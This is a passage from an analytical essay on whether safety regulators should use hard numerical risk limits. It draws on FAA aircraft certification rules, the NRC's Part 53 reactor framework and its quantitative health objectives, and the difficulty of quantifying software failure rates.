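- once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining probability of catastrophe is still remote, or on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour;
- the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

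These come on top of the usual requirement, so a design that used the full allowance for both the hidden failure and the remaining risk would still fail, at 10⁻⁸, ten times too high. The reverser in the example meets the average goal and both added numerical limits, but it does not comply because the manufacturer could practically add another lock. After the Lauda Air crash, the FAA ordered a third lock on the thrust reverser system, so that three things would have to go wrong instead of two. If the extra lock in the example also had a 1-in-1,000 chance of having failed unnoticed, the calculated probability would fall to 10⁻¹². That figure deserves little weight, since a single overlooked common cause could make the true probability much higher, but the design is clearly better with the extra lock.

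Some steps in an assessment have no numbers. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate how often pilots or mechanics will make mistakes. If safety depends on a pilot's response, the manufacturer consults pilots, engineers and human factors specialists, and tests the difficult cases in a simulator or in flight. If the warning is recognizable and the workload reasonable, the analyst may assume that the pilot will respond correctly. That assumption proved wrong in the two 737 MAX crashes. The treatment of maintenance is stricter. If the calculation depends on an inspection every 1,000 hours, the manufacturer may have to make that inspection a mandatory limitation on the airplane, so that an airline cannot lengthen the interval and make the calculation invalid.

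The FAA then decides whether the whole package shows compliance, including whether the manufacturer has justified the assumptions and data behind its calculations.

Another way to handle a reverser is to show that the pilots can still control the airplane if it deploys. Until 2024 the regulation recognized only this method, although the FAA had long approved airplanes on the argument that deployment was extremely improbable. When the FAA proposed adding the improbability argument to the rule, Air Tech Consulting objected and said there had been three deployments in the previous year. The agency replied that no reverser had deployed in any of those incidents, and that they were either false warnings or cases where one lock had failed and another had held.

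In June 2023, after the comment period had closed, a reverser deployed in flight on a FedEx MD-11. The FAA had not certified the MD-11 under the reliability option. But Boeing had shown that the airplane was controllable with a reverser open in only part of its flight envelope, and had relied on a safety assessment of the reverser for the rest. One event is not enough to show that a very low probability was miscalculated, but it gives some support to the objection, because an airplane that pilots can fly with a reverser open is safe even if the probability estimate is wrong.

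### What a sharp line does with uncertain estimates

The main argument against a sharp line at 10⁻⁹ per hour is that analysts don't know which side of it a design is on. Suppose their median estimate for the rate of a catastrophic failure condition is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, half the goal, and they see a 5% chance that the true rate is more than ten times that estimate. Risk analysts call the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, here ten, an error factor. They often assume that uncertainty about a failure rate is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve.

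In a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. An error factor of 10 therefore gives a standard deviation, on the logarithmic scale, of

ln(10) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

The goal of 10⁻⁹ is twice the median, so it is ln(2), or 0.69, above the median on the same scale. That is about half a standard deviation, so the chance that the true rate exceeds the goal is about 31%.

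A hard limit that looked at the median would pass this design, even though there is nearly a one-in-three chance that it exceeds the limit. The mean gives a different answer:

5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × e^(1.40² ÷ 2) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹

The mean is above the median because the estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. If the true rate is ten times the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the estimate is too low by 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, but it can never be too high by more than 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA asks for an average over the life of the fleet, which is closer to the mean. A regulator with a limit of exactly 10⁻⁹ would accept or refuse this design depending on whether the analysts reported the median or the mean.

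A hard limit is also a poor way to tell which of two designs is safer. Suppose a second design has a median of 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the same error factor, with independent errors. Under a hard limit on the median, the regulator would accept the first design and refuse the second, but there is about a 24% chance that the refused design is safer. If the two medians were 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, that chance would be 46%, and the regulator would do little better than choosing at random.

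A defender of hard limits could sensibly reply that the regulator should demand a margin, by requiring analysts to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10⁻⁹. With an error factor of 10, the median would then have to be 10⁻¹⁰ or lower. This would work if everyone knew the error factor, but that is also an estimate, and the size of the margin depends on it.

| Error factor | Chance that a design with a median of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ exceeds 10⁻⁹ | Mean for that design | Median needed for 95% confidence |
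|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 31% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 30 | 37% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An applicant who persuaded the regulator that the error factor was 3 instead of 30 would get a limit ten times looser. The dispute would then shift from the failure rate to its uncertainty, which is harder to settle with data.

Uncertainty explains why the FAA doesn't insist on exactly 10⁻⁹, but not why it always errs in the applicant's favor. With an error factor of 10, a design with a median of 3 × 10⁻⁹, the limit of the FAA's factor of three, has about a 78% chance of truly exceeding 10⁻⁹, and its mean is 8 × 10⁻⁹. The same uncertainty could equally justify accepting nothing above a third of the goal. Leniency is reasonable only if something other than the number prevents bad designs from being certified.

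### Rules that ignore probability

Aviation relies mostly on the single-failure rule for this. Engineers must assume that any one part or connection will fail on any given flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA allows few exceptions. It may accept a single failure if catastrophe would also require extremely remote weather or operating conditions, or if the failure is so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen.

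This makes sense because nobody has enough experience with a single part to show that it fails less often than once in a billion hours. If two independent parts would both have to fail, each needs to average only about 32,000 hours between failures, which airlines' maintenance records can confirm.

The FAA dropped the rule from the general regulation by mistake in 1970, though it made the rule explicit for flight controls that same year and for engines in 1977. According to the FAA, manufacturers kept following the rule everywhere, and the agency restored it to the general regulation in 2024. Supporters of hard limits may find the 54-year gap alarming, but the manufacturers' behavior is also evidence that engineers will keep a design rule they believe in without being forced to.

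Another part of the 2024 rule requires manufacturers to consider how a failed system would change the loads on the airplane's structure. Bombardier, Airbus and the Canadian regulator asked the FAA to exclude single failures that an applicant could show to be extremely improbable. Boeing agreed with the FAA that single failures should count regardless of their probability. The FAA kept them in, citing its 1988 guidance that a single failure generally could not be accepted as extremely improbable, and said that excluding them would reduce safety.

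The FAA no longer sets a probability target for flight-control jams themselves. A loose object, ice or a corroded bearing can fix a rudder or control column in place. The old rule let manufacturers argue that a jam was extremely improbable, but they had generally been unable to show this, except for jams in the short time just before landing. Manufacturers must now assume that the jam happens and show that the airplane can still land safely. They must also show that, given the jam, the chance of further failures that would prevent a safe landing is 1 in 1,000 or less.

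A jam just before touchdown leaves too little time and altitude to demonstrate a recovery, so the FAA first proposed to excuse such jams if the manufacturer could show that they were extremely improbable. Gulfstream and two trade associations, GAMA and AIA, wanted them excused whatever their probability, as an advisory group had recommended in 2002. The FAA dropped the probability test but required manufacturers to minimize the risk as far as practical. Airbus asked for the same treatment for jams during takeoff, when the exposure is also short. The FAA refused because designers can do something about those jams. De Havilland wanted to keep counting the short exposure in its favor for some jams during takeoff, but the FAA said it could not do so for jams covered by the new requirement.

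The FAA treats a few other hazards similarly, by regulating something it can check. Evacuations happen in too many ways for it to calculate how often passengers will need the emergency slides and lights, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests. For brakes, a separate regulation limits how much a single failure may lengthen the stopping distance, and doesn't require anyone to calculate how often one will occur.

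### The dispute over 1 in 1,000

The most disputed number in the 2024 rule was the 1-in-1,000 limit. The FAA originally proposed applying it to every significant latent failure (one that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition) that manufacturers could not practically eliminate. According to the FAA's account of the comments, many commenters thought the limit was too broad, though for different reasons.

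| Who commented | What they wanted | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| Garmin | Move the limit to guidance, because it would apply even where a disaster needed three, four or five failures | Moved it |
| Garmin | Exempt a system that is safe enough even if the latent failure has already happened | Added the exemption |
| Bombardier and the Brazilian and Canadian regulators | Remove the limit to match the European rule | Removed it |
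| EASA | Explain why the American rule should differ | Adopted the European approach, with Garmin's exemption |
| Boeing, Gulfstream, GAMA and AIA | Let the acceptable latent risk depend on the probability and severity of the outcome | Put this approach in guidance, for catastrophic conditions only |

The reverser with the extra lock illustrates Garmin's argument. Even if the control valve has already failed, the reverser deploys only when there is a short circuit (10⁻⁶ per hour) and the extra lock has failed (1 in 1,000), so the probability is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Requiring mechanics to inspect the valve more often would therefore reduce the risk very little. It might even do harm, since the FAA itself notes that complicated maintenance on the flight line, away from a proper workshop, raises the risk of mistakes.

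The FAA kept the limit for catastrophes that need only two failures, the one case for which an advisory group had recommended it in 2010. GAMA and AIA preferred the FAA's proposed wording, while Airbus and Gulfstream preferred Europe's. Boeing wanted to apply the 1 in 1,000 limit to each latent failure over the longest time it could stay hidden. The FAA followed Europe and applied it to the combined probability of all the latent failures that could combine with the same active failure. If a short circuit could cause a disaster together with either of two latent failures, each with a probability of 0.8 in 1,000, the design would meet the limit under Boeing's wording but fails it under the final rule because the total is 1.6 in 1,000.

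Manufacturers got much of what they asked for, and a critic could call this the kind of pressure that hard limits are meant to resist. The FAA's reasons had as much to do with matching Europe's rules as with safety. Companies that sell airplanes in both markets have to satisfy both regulators, and several commenters complained about having to prove the same design twice. But the agency rejected some objections. It kept the number where a single further failure could destroy the airplane, and chose the stricter way of adding it up. It also publicly explained its changes, as it had when it changed the numerical limits for rocket launches.

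### Whether the words keep their meaning

A verbal criterion can change its meaning without anyone amending the law, as "extremely remote" did in the FAA's regulations. From at least 1945, American rules used the phrase for a failure that nobody expected to happen in service. The FAA later began to call such a failure "extremely improbable", and "extremely remote" became the name of the next, less strict class, at 10⁻⁷. Two sections of the regulations still use the phrase in its old sense, and the FAA had to explain in its 2024 rule that the new definition does not apply there. An engineer who missed the explanation could allow a failure probability a hundred times too high.

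The FAA defends the change by saying that only the wording is different. In 2001 it said both phrases were meant to identify a condition "not anticipated to occur in service on any transport category airplane". Yet the test has become somewhat looser in practice. The FAA now explains that it can judge only one application at a time, so the manufacturer has to consider all airplanes of the type seeking approval. If there were twenty airplane types, each with a fleet of 1,000 and one condition at 10⁻⁹, the expected number of occurrences would be 1.2, and someone considering all the types together should anticipate an accident.

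A number would not have prevented that, because the law would still need words to specify which airplanes to count. A number would have prevented the confusion over "extremely remote", but the guidance also prevents it, as long as engineers have the verbal terms and the numbers side by side.

The terms for severity are a more serious problem, because reclassifying a condition from catastrophic to hazardous makes a hundredfold higher probability acceptable. Under the rule, a hazardous condition may kill a "relatively small number" of people other than the crew, while a catastrophic one causes "multiple fatalities". The Canadian regulator wanted to treat any death as catastrophic, but the FAA refused, citing its own past decisions, industry practice and the European definition. The FAA had proposed a note explaining that a small number meant one, but withdrew it after Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier,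 Garmin, GAMA and AIA objected that this was too restrictive. It acknowledged that manufacturers had interpreted the phrase differently depending on the size of the airplane, the number of people aboard and the size of the fleet, and said it would continue to accept this.

The current guidance still defines "multiple" as two or more. Read strictly, that leaves one as the only possible "small number", which is the interpretation the FAA declined to write down. The target for a failure that would kill two or three passengers on a large airplane may therefore depend on how these terms are interpreted. A hard limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic conditions would not resolve this, since the manufacturer would first have to decide whether the condition was catastrophic.

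Bombardier and Garmin had asked the FAA to keep the definitions in guidance, where it could revise them more easily, but the FAA put them in the regulation itself, in a new section 25.4. The definitions there include no numerical probabilities. The 10⁻⁹ figure remains in the guidance, where by the same reasoning the agency could more easily revise it.

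## Goals kept out of the rule: nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also keeps its numerical risk goals out of its binding rules. Between 2020 and 2023, its staff drafted a rule for new kinds of reactor that would have turned those goals into limits, but the commissioners who run the agency refused to make that change. Under the rule that took effect in April 2026, each applicant proposes its own measure of total risk and has to persuade the NRC to accept it.

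### From words to numbers

Before the NRC can license a reactor, it must have "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public, a phrase that neither Congress nor the agency's regulations define. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission's recommendations led the NRC to write down how safe it wanted reactors to be. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, traces what followed. In a 1986 policy statement, the NRC set two goals in words:

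- nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual;
- the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

The NRC then added two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) to show what it meant by "significant". The risk that a reactor accident will promptly kill an average person living near the plant should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents combined. For the nearby population, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

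| Cause of death | Yearly background risk the NRC uses | Yearly risk allowed from the plant (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 5 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 2,000) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 2 million) |
| Cancer | 2 × 10⁻³ (1 in 500) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 500,000) |

Together these come to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, not far above the one in a million at which British regulators stop asking for further proof. The NRC wrote that it would never regard a death from a nuclear plant as "a routine or permissible event", but it also said that a plant above the 0.1% level would not necessarily pose a "significant additional risk". A plant that misses the QHOs might therefore still be safe enough, although meeting them does satisfy the verbal goals.

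The background rates date from the 1970s. By 2022 the accident rate had risen to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, largely because of drug overdoses, while the cancer rate had fallen to 1.4 × 10⁻³. If the NRC updated its figures, the accident risk allowed from reactors would rise because more Americans were dying of overdoses, and the cancer risk allowed would fall because fewer were dying of cancer. The cancer rate also varies between groups. For Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders it was about 0.9 × 10⁻³, so the usual allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is 0.22% of their background risk. White considers a background rate of 1.5 to 2 × 10⁻³ conservative because it covers every group, but this seems backward, since a higher background rate lets a plant add more risk. All these differences are within a factor of about two, which matters little for an order-of-magnitude goal but could decide whether a plant meets a hard limit.

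### The working surrogates

It takes three stages of analysis to compare a plant with the QHOs. A Level 1 probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents would damage the reactor core. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material would escape, and Level 3 where it would go and whom it would harm. To avoid doing all this for every plant, NRC staff worked backward from the QHOs to two figures that need only the earlier stages:

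- core damage frequency, the yearly chance of severe damage to the nuclear fuel;
- large early release frequency, the yearly chance that a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

The staff relied on a full risk assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia. In the worst early release they considered, a person near the plant had about a 3% chance of prompt death. If every large early release were that bad, the accident QHO would allow a frequency of

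5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.03 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year

which the staff rounded down to 10⁻⁵. For cancer they assumed that the containment building always fails when the core is damaged, and used a release that gives a person within ten miles a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer. The allowed frequency of core damage is then

2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.004 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year

which they rounded down to 10⁻⁴. A plant exactly at this benchmark would pose a cancer risk of no more than 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year under these assumptions, a fifth of what the QHO allows. To meet both benchmarks, a plant whose core damage frequency is 10⁻⁴ must prevent a large early release in at least nine out of ten core-damage accidents.

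White points out how cautious these assumptions are. The release behind the 3% figure accounted for 8% of Surry's risk of prompt death, and the release behind the 0.4% figure accounted for less than 0.2% of its cancer risk. Surry's total risk of prompt death was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year, roughly a thirtieth of the QHO.

The surrogates are also specific to one kind of reactor. Surry is a large light-water reactor, cooled by ordinary water, with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts. A 5-megawatt microreactor contains far less radioactive material, so its core could be damaged much more often than once in 10,000 years and the reactor would still meet the QHOs. In a molten-salt reactor, the fuel may already be liquid, so it is unclear what "core damage" would mean.

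### Why the goals do not apply to single plants

The commissioners have said several times since 1989 that staff should not hold individual plants to the safety goals. In a 1995 policy statement they wrote that the goals "are intended to be applied generically". The goals are a test of whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough, and each plant has to comply with those regulations.

This made sense for the existing plants because detailed rules already governed their siting, design, maintenance and operation. Engineers designed and built those plants without calculating a core damage frequency. When analysts later calculated it, the results were fairly similar from plant to plant and met the surrogates. White quotes Commissioner Crowell's argument that the older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52 of the NRC's regulations, need no binding measure of total risk because meeting all their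 detailed requirements is enough to show that a plant is safe. When operators ask to depart from one of those requirements, they do use the surrogates to show how much the change would add to the plant's risk.

Another reason to apply the goals generically is statistical. A single reactor with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year would have one core damage accident every 10,000 years on average, so its operating record can never confirm the figure. A fleet of 100 such reactors would average one accident a century, which people can at least compare with history.

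### The staff's draft

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor technology. The detailed requirements in Parts 50 and 52 assume large light-water reactors, so a company with a gas-cooled or molten-salt design has to ask for many exemptions. The new rule, Part 53, would replace much of that detail with broader criteria, and applicants could choose whether to use it.

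The staff's early drafts, from 2020, and the version that went to the commissioners on March 1, 2023, all required applicants to show that their plants would meet the QHOs. This would have been the first time the NRC made the QHOs a condition of getting a license.

White did not want the QHOs themselves in the rule, but his paper contains what may be the best argument for some requirement of this kind. The NRC's dose limits apply to normal operation and credible accidents, but they do not limit the total risk from many very unlikely accidents. Under an industry method that the NRC has endorsed, analysts can screen out any event sequence with a frequency below 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If a design had 500 such sequences, each with a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year and each ending in core damage, their combined frequency would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, twice the benchmark. The old design rules helped limit that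 total, but Part 53 would drop many of those rules.

Opponents said nobody can measure the effects the QHOs describe. Stein (2022), in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, objected to using them in a performance-based rule, where the regulator is supposed to judge a plant by its results. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* likewise calls them "not a viable metric in a performance-based rule".

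The opponents are right about measurement. Suppose 100,000 people live near a plant that exactly meets the cancer QHO. At the current national rate, about 140 of them die each year of cancers the plant didn't cause, with a standard deviation of about 12 from chance alone. The plant adds an average of 0.2 deaths a year. Even if those deaths came at a steady rate and the background rate never changed, the cumulative excess would take about 14,000 years to reach two standard deviations of the cumulative total. In reality the risk comes mostly from an accident that will probably never happen, so the record would usually show no effect from the plant.

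However, the same is true of a single plant's core damage frequency and of aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators can still require a calculation before they let a plant operate. The objection is much stronger against a duty to comply with the QHOs throughout a plant's life, since the operator would have to keep a Level 3 assessment up to date and could violate the rule because the model changed.

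### Four votes against the limit

All four sitting commissioners rejected the QHOs as a requirement but disagreed about what should replace them. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) gives the dates of their votes, and White summarizes their reasons.

| Commissioner | Date of vote | What should happen to the QHOs |
|---|---|---|
| Caputo | July 18, 2023 | Delete them from the rule and keep them as a gauge of safety significance |
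| Wright | October 2, 2023 | Let applicants define their own risk metric, which could still be the QHOs or core damage frequency |
| Hanson (chair) | October 30, 2023 | Require a "comprehensive risk metric", because the QHOs alone would be too inflexible |
| Crowell | December 22, 2023 | Require a more general risk metric, with public examination of what applicants propose |

Commissioner Caputo made the most direct case against a limit in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, where she argued for deleting the paragraph that contained the QHOs. She said the paragraph contradicted the policy that the safety goals are not for specific plants. She also said it ignored cost, which she argued the NRC must consider in any regulatory action that goes beyond what adequate protection requires.

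To illustrate the second argument, suppose a proposed reactor has a calculated cancer risk of 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, twice the objective, and 100,000 people live nearby. Halving the risk would prevent about 12 deaths on average over 60 years. A hard limit would require the owner to make that reduction whether it cost $10 million or $10 billion. The NRC had already said that a plant above the 0.1% level might pose no significant additional risk, so it would be hard to argue that adequate protection always required the expense.

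But an agency can weigh costs once, when it chooses a limit, rather than for every plant. The duty to consider cost is therefore a better argument against using the QHOs without further analysis than against setting any numerical limit. The argument from past policy is weaker for Part 53 than for the older rules. Under those rules, detailed design requirements limited each plant's risk, so the goals could stay generic, but Part 53 was meant to remove many of those requirements.

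In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0021*, Crowell supported letting applicants propose a metric. But he warned that if the rule did not require basic safety information, NRC staff might be unable to judge a design and would have only nonbinding guidance to rely on. He wanted the rule itself to contain enough to make decisions predictable and enforceable.

The commissioners compromised. In *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2024), the memo from the Commission's secretary conveying their decision, they told the staff to take out the QHOs and have applicants propose one or more metrics that approximate the plant's total risk. The metrics should cover every mode of operation and every hazard as far as practicable, though applicants could use simplified methods if they justified them. Operators would not have to show continuously that they still met the metric, and its approval would not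 prove that a plant was adequately safe, since "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough.'"

The commissioners also removed design requirements to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", although they kept design objectives for limiting routine releases. In Britain, a similar duty largely determines how far risk must be reduced when it falls between the two numerical levels. Part 53 would therefore have neither a fixed limit on total risk nor a British-style duty to keep reducing it through design.

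### Who wanted a number

The NRC published the revised proposal in October 2024 and received 152 submissions. The agency's replies (NRC, 2026) show that few commenters wanted the QHOs back as a limit.

Tom Gurdziel, commenting as an individual, wanted an "actual number set" for acceptable risk. Another commenter wanted the QHOs in the rule because they put human health ahead of efficiency. A third complained that the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones, but did not ask for a particular number.

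Two industry groups, the Nuclear Energy Institute (the main trade association) and the United States Nuclear Industry Council, asked the NRC to move the whole requirement for a risk metric into guidance. They argued that designs differ too much for one approach. The developer of a conventional reactor might keep using core damage frequency, while the developer of a microreactor might instead show that even its worst credible accident would expose people outside the site to only a small radiation dose. Hybrid Power Technologies, which filed dozens of submissions, wanted the section deleted and called it a "back-door" attempt to restore the QHOs.

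Others wanted to keep a requirement but avoid a fixed number. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which advocates for new reactors and published White's paper, supported the risk metric but wanted the NRC to accept qualitative evaluations too. It argued that the metric would show that plants licensed under Part 53 were as safe as existing plants that meet the safety goals. It also asked the NRC to remove explicit references to the QHOs from the rule so that they would not become a requirement in practice.

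One commenter expanded on the complaint about "safe enough", objecting that the proposal used terms such as "adequate protection", "appropriate level of safety" and "acceptable risk" without defining how much risk each allowed. The commenter thought it unrealistic to expect a company to invent a risk metric and get it approved in a single application, because past metrics had taken years of research and several layers of approval. The commenter expected applicants to fall back on the QHOs and warned that the NRC might hold similar plants to different standards. But the same commenter also wanted references to the QHOs removed, and suggested that the NRC take its definition of acceptable risk from the Clean Air Act.

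The NRC changed little in response. It told those who wanted the QHOs that these were one acceptable approach and that applicants could propose others. It denied that the QHOs would become a requirement in practice and said that more guidance was coming. It also refused to move the metric into guidance, saying that this would remove a foundation of the rule and reduce certainty. It explained that "adequate protection" is the legal minimum for the agency's decision as a whole, while the applicant's metric must provide an "appropriate level of safety". When one commenter objected that performance should be measurable, the NRC replied that its policy had long allowed calculated outcomes as well. This also answers the earlier objection to using the QHOs in a performance-based rule, because it shows that having to calculate compliance rather than measure it was not by itself a sufficient reason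 to reject them.

It did accept one change Caputo had sought. Applicants may now use other systematic methods to evaluate risk instead of the PRA that the proposal had required.

### The final rule

The NRC published its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* on March 30, 2026, and it took effect on April 29. The framework separates two kinds of event. The first is the design-basis accident, which engineers assume will happen and analyze deterministically to decide what the plant's safety equipment must be able to do. Section 53.210 sets the criteria for these accidents, and the applicant must provide design features and operating controls that meet them. A regulator can limit the consequences of such an accident without knowing how likely it is. The NRC has long done this when approving reactor sites, with a limit of 25 rem for a member of the public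 in any credible accident. An NRC technical report of 2007 put the lower threshold for early death at 100 rem, four times that limit.

Section 53.220 covers the other events an applicant must analyze, including very unlikely ones. The final text contains no number (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*). The plant's equipment, staff and programs must be capable and reliable enough to deal with these events, and the plant must have defense in depth. The analysis of public risk must include comprehensive risk metrics that meet "associated risk performance objectives", which must be acceptable to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety".

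This is a binding verbal criterion, with a number or other measure that the applicant proposes and the regulator agrees to. It resembles aviation's "extremely improbable", but the FAA publishes one figure for every manufacturer, whereas the NRC accepts the QHOs without saying how far another metric may depart from them. Two reactors could each pose a cancer risk of 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and one could fail the QHO while the other passed on a metric its owner had proposed. Whether that happens depends on how carefully NRC staff compare the metrics.

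The lack of a definition of "safe enough" is therefore less of a problem for applicants than some of them claimed, because a company that wants certainty can use the QHOs, which the NRC has already said it will accept. People who live near a reactor are affected more, because they cannot look up the highest risk the NRC would accept. Putting the QHOs in the rule would have given them a limit, but one that the NRC considered stricter than necessary.

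The agency began to fill the gap in August 2026, almost four months after the rule took effect. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), DG-1443, describes methods its staff would accept for developing metrics and objectives. The public had until September 21 to comment. Even a final version would be guidance, so applicants could propose other methods.

### Without the single-failure criterion

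Part 53 also omits the single-failure criterion, which had protected reactors against errors in risk calculations. Under this criterion, found in the NRC's older general design criteria, engineers must assume that one component of a safety system fails and show that the system still works. Aviation's single-failure rule is similar.

Part 53 relies on risk evaluation and defense in depth instead. According to the definition reproduced in Lexaris, a legal database, defense in depth means two or more independent layers of protection that compensate for uncertainty, so that safety never depends only on one layer, "no matter how robust".

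Suppose a reactor has an emergency cooling system with one pump. Under the single-failure criterion, engineers must assume that the pump fails, so the system needs a second pump or another way to move the water. Under Part 53, one pump could be enough if the safety analysis did not rely exclusively on it, perhaps because the containment would hold any radioactive material that escaped from the fuel. This could avoid the expense of a second pump that would add little to safety, but it could also leave the containment as the only protection after an ordinary pump failure.

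The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted even the defense-in-depth section removed. It called the section prescriptive and noted that in 2019 the commissioners had told staff not to apply the single-failure criterion to certain valves in a small reactor designed by NuScale. The institute took this to mean that the NRC should not insist on deterministic rules where risk analysis shows they are unnecessary. But it also asked the NRC to keep the traditional approach, including the single-failure criterion, as an option. The NRC kept the section and added the word "exclusively" to make clear that the section did not forbid single failures. It declined to write the old criterion into Part 53, though designers may still follow it.

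The NRC kept defense in depth because analysts may be wrong about how a new reactor will behave. This is also a good argument for a single-failure rule, which applies regardless of the calculated result. Under Part 53, engineers have to judge whether two layers are independent, and how much protection is enough, for designs with little or no operating experience. New York's state energy agency complained that Part 53 only vaguely defines the uncertainties engineers must consider. The NRC replied that it had balanced flexibility against certainty.

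The older rules may become more flexible too. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and, where feasible, to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety reviews concentrate on credible risks. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes to leave the thresholds for sorting events to guidance. It would also let applicants depart from the general design criteria in Part 50 without an exemption, and propose risk-informed alternatives to other detailed requirements. The commissioners could keep the safety goals generic because those requirements already limited the risk from each plant. If applicants can replace enough of them, Part 50 will need another way to limit a plant's total risk, as Part 53 did.

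## The case against failure probabilities for software and design errors

The calculations behind aviation and nuclear targets start from how often parts break, but wear doesn't cause design errors. Some engineers conclude that regulators should not ask for a failure probability for such errors. They would rather regulators check how carefully the manufacturer specified, wrote and tested the design.

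Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a student's program for deciding whether radar echoes came from a missile. In one line, the student typed y[i] where the formula needed y[j]. The program passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases, but the mistake caused 1,297 failures over the next million cases. At that rate, the mistake had about a 77% chance of getting through the acceptance test.

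A design error in software does have a failure rate, in a sense. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs arrive more or less at random, so its failures look random too. The rate therefore depends on both the program and its environment. A navigation program that mishandles the 180° meridian might never fail over the Atlantic but fail on every flight from Tokyo to Los Angeles. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

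### Assurance levels in place of a failure rate

In aircraft certification, manufacturers control design errors through development assurance, meaning evidence about how carefully they did the work. One industry standard, ARP4754, covers the airplane and its systems, where many errors begin as a wrong or missing requirement. Another, DO-178C, covers software. The required rigor depends on the worst failure condition an error could contribute to.

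| Worst failure condition | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Each condition must be shown to affect its decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Each decision must come out both ways |
| Major | C | 62 | Each statement must run |
| Minor | D | 26 | No requirement |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | No requirement |

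Suppose a line of code allows the thrust reverser to open only if the airplane is on the ground and the throttle is at idle. At level C, one test with both conditions true is enough, because it runs the statement that opens the reverser. Level B adds a test in which the reverser stays shut. Level A requires three tests, one with both conditions true and two in which only one condition is true, a different one each time. The level A tests would catch the error if a programmer had written "or" instead of "and", which the tests for levels C and B could miss.

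The standard doesn't assign a failure rate to any of these levels, although engineers often treat level A as equivalent to 10⁻⁹ per hour because both apply to catastrophic conditions. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The committee behind an earlier edition had tried to develop numerical requirements for software errors and gave up for the same reason. Calculations for the aviation goal of 10⁻⁹ therefore exclude software faults.

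There are good practical reasons for this. An analyst who had to put a software failure rate into the fault tree would have to either guess a low one or choose a cautious one that outweighed everything else. If two flight-control channels ran the same program, for example, an assumed software failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would make the calculated risk a thousand times the goal, whatever the engineers did to the hardware, and they would learn nothing about where to look for mistakes. A manufacturer that finds a design error can also remove it from every airplane, which it can't do with wear, and time spent defending a number leaves less time to look for such errors.

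In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2024) adds that once targets are low enough, failures that nobody anticipated in the design are likely to dominate, and fault trees do not include those failures.

### How long a test would have to run

The main argument against a number for software is mathematical. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of r per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is

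e^(−rT)

Testers who have seen no failures want to know which values of r they can rule out. If r were so high that a clean test had less than a 5% chance, the clean test would be surprising. The boundary is where e^(−rT) = 0.05, which gives

r = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

If a program runs for T hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour. To bring that bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the program must run for 3 × 10⁹ hours without failing, or about 342,000 years on one unit. A thousand units would need about 342 years. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/T. Engineers will want to fix the fault, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new one, and the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time again.

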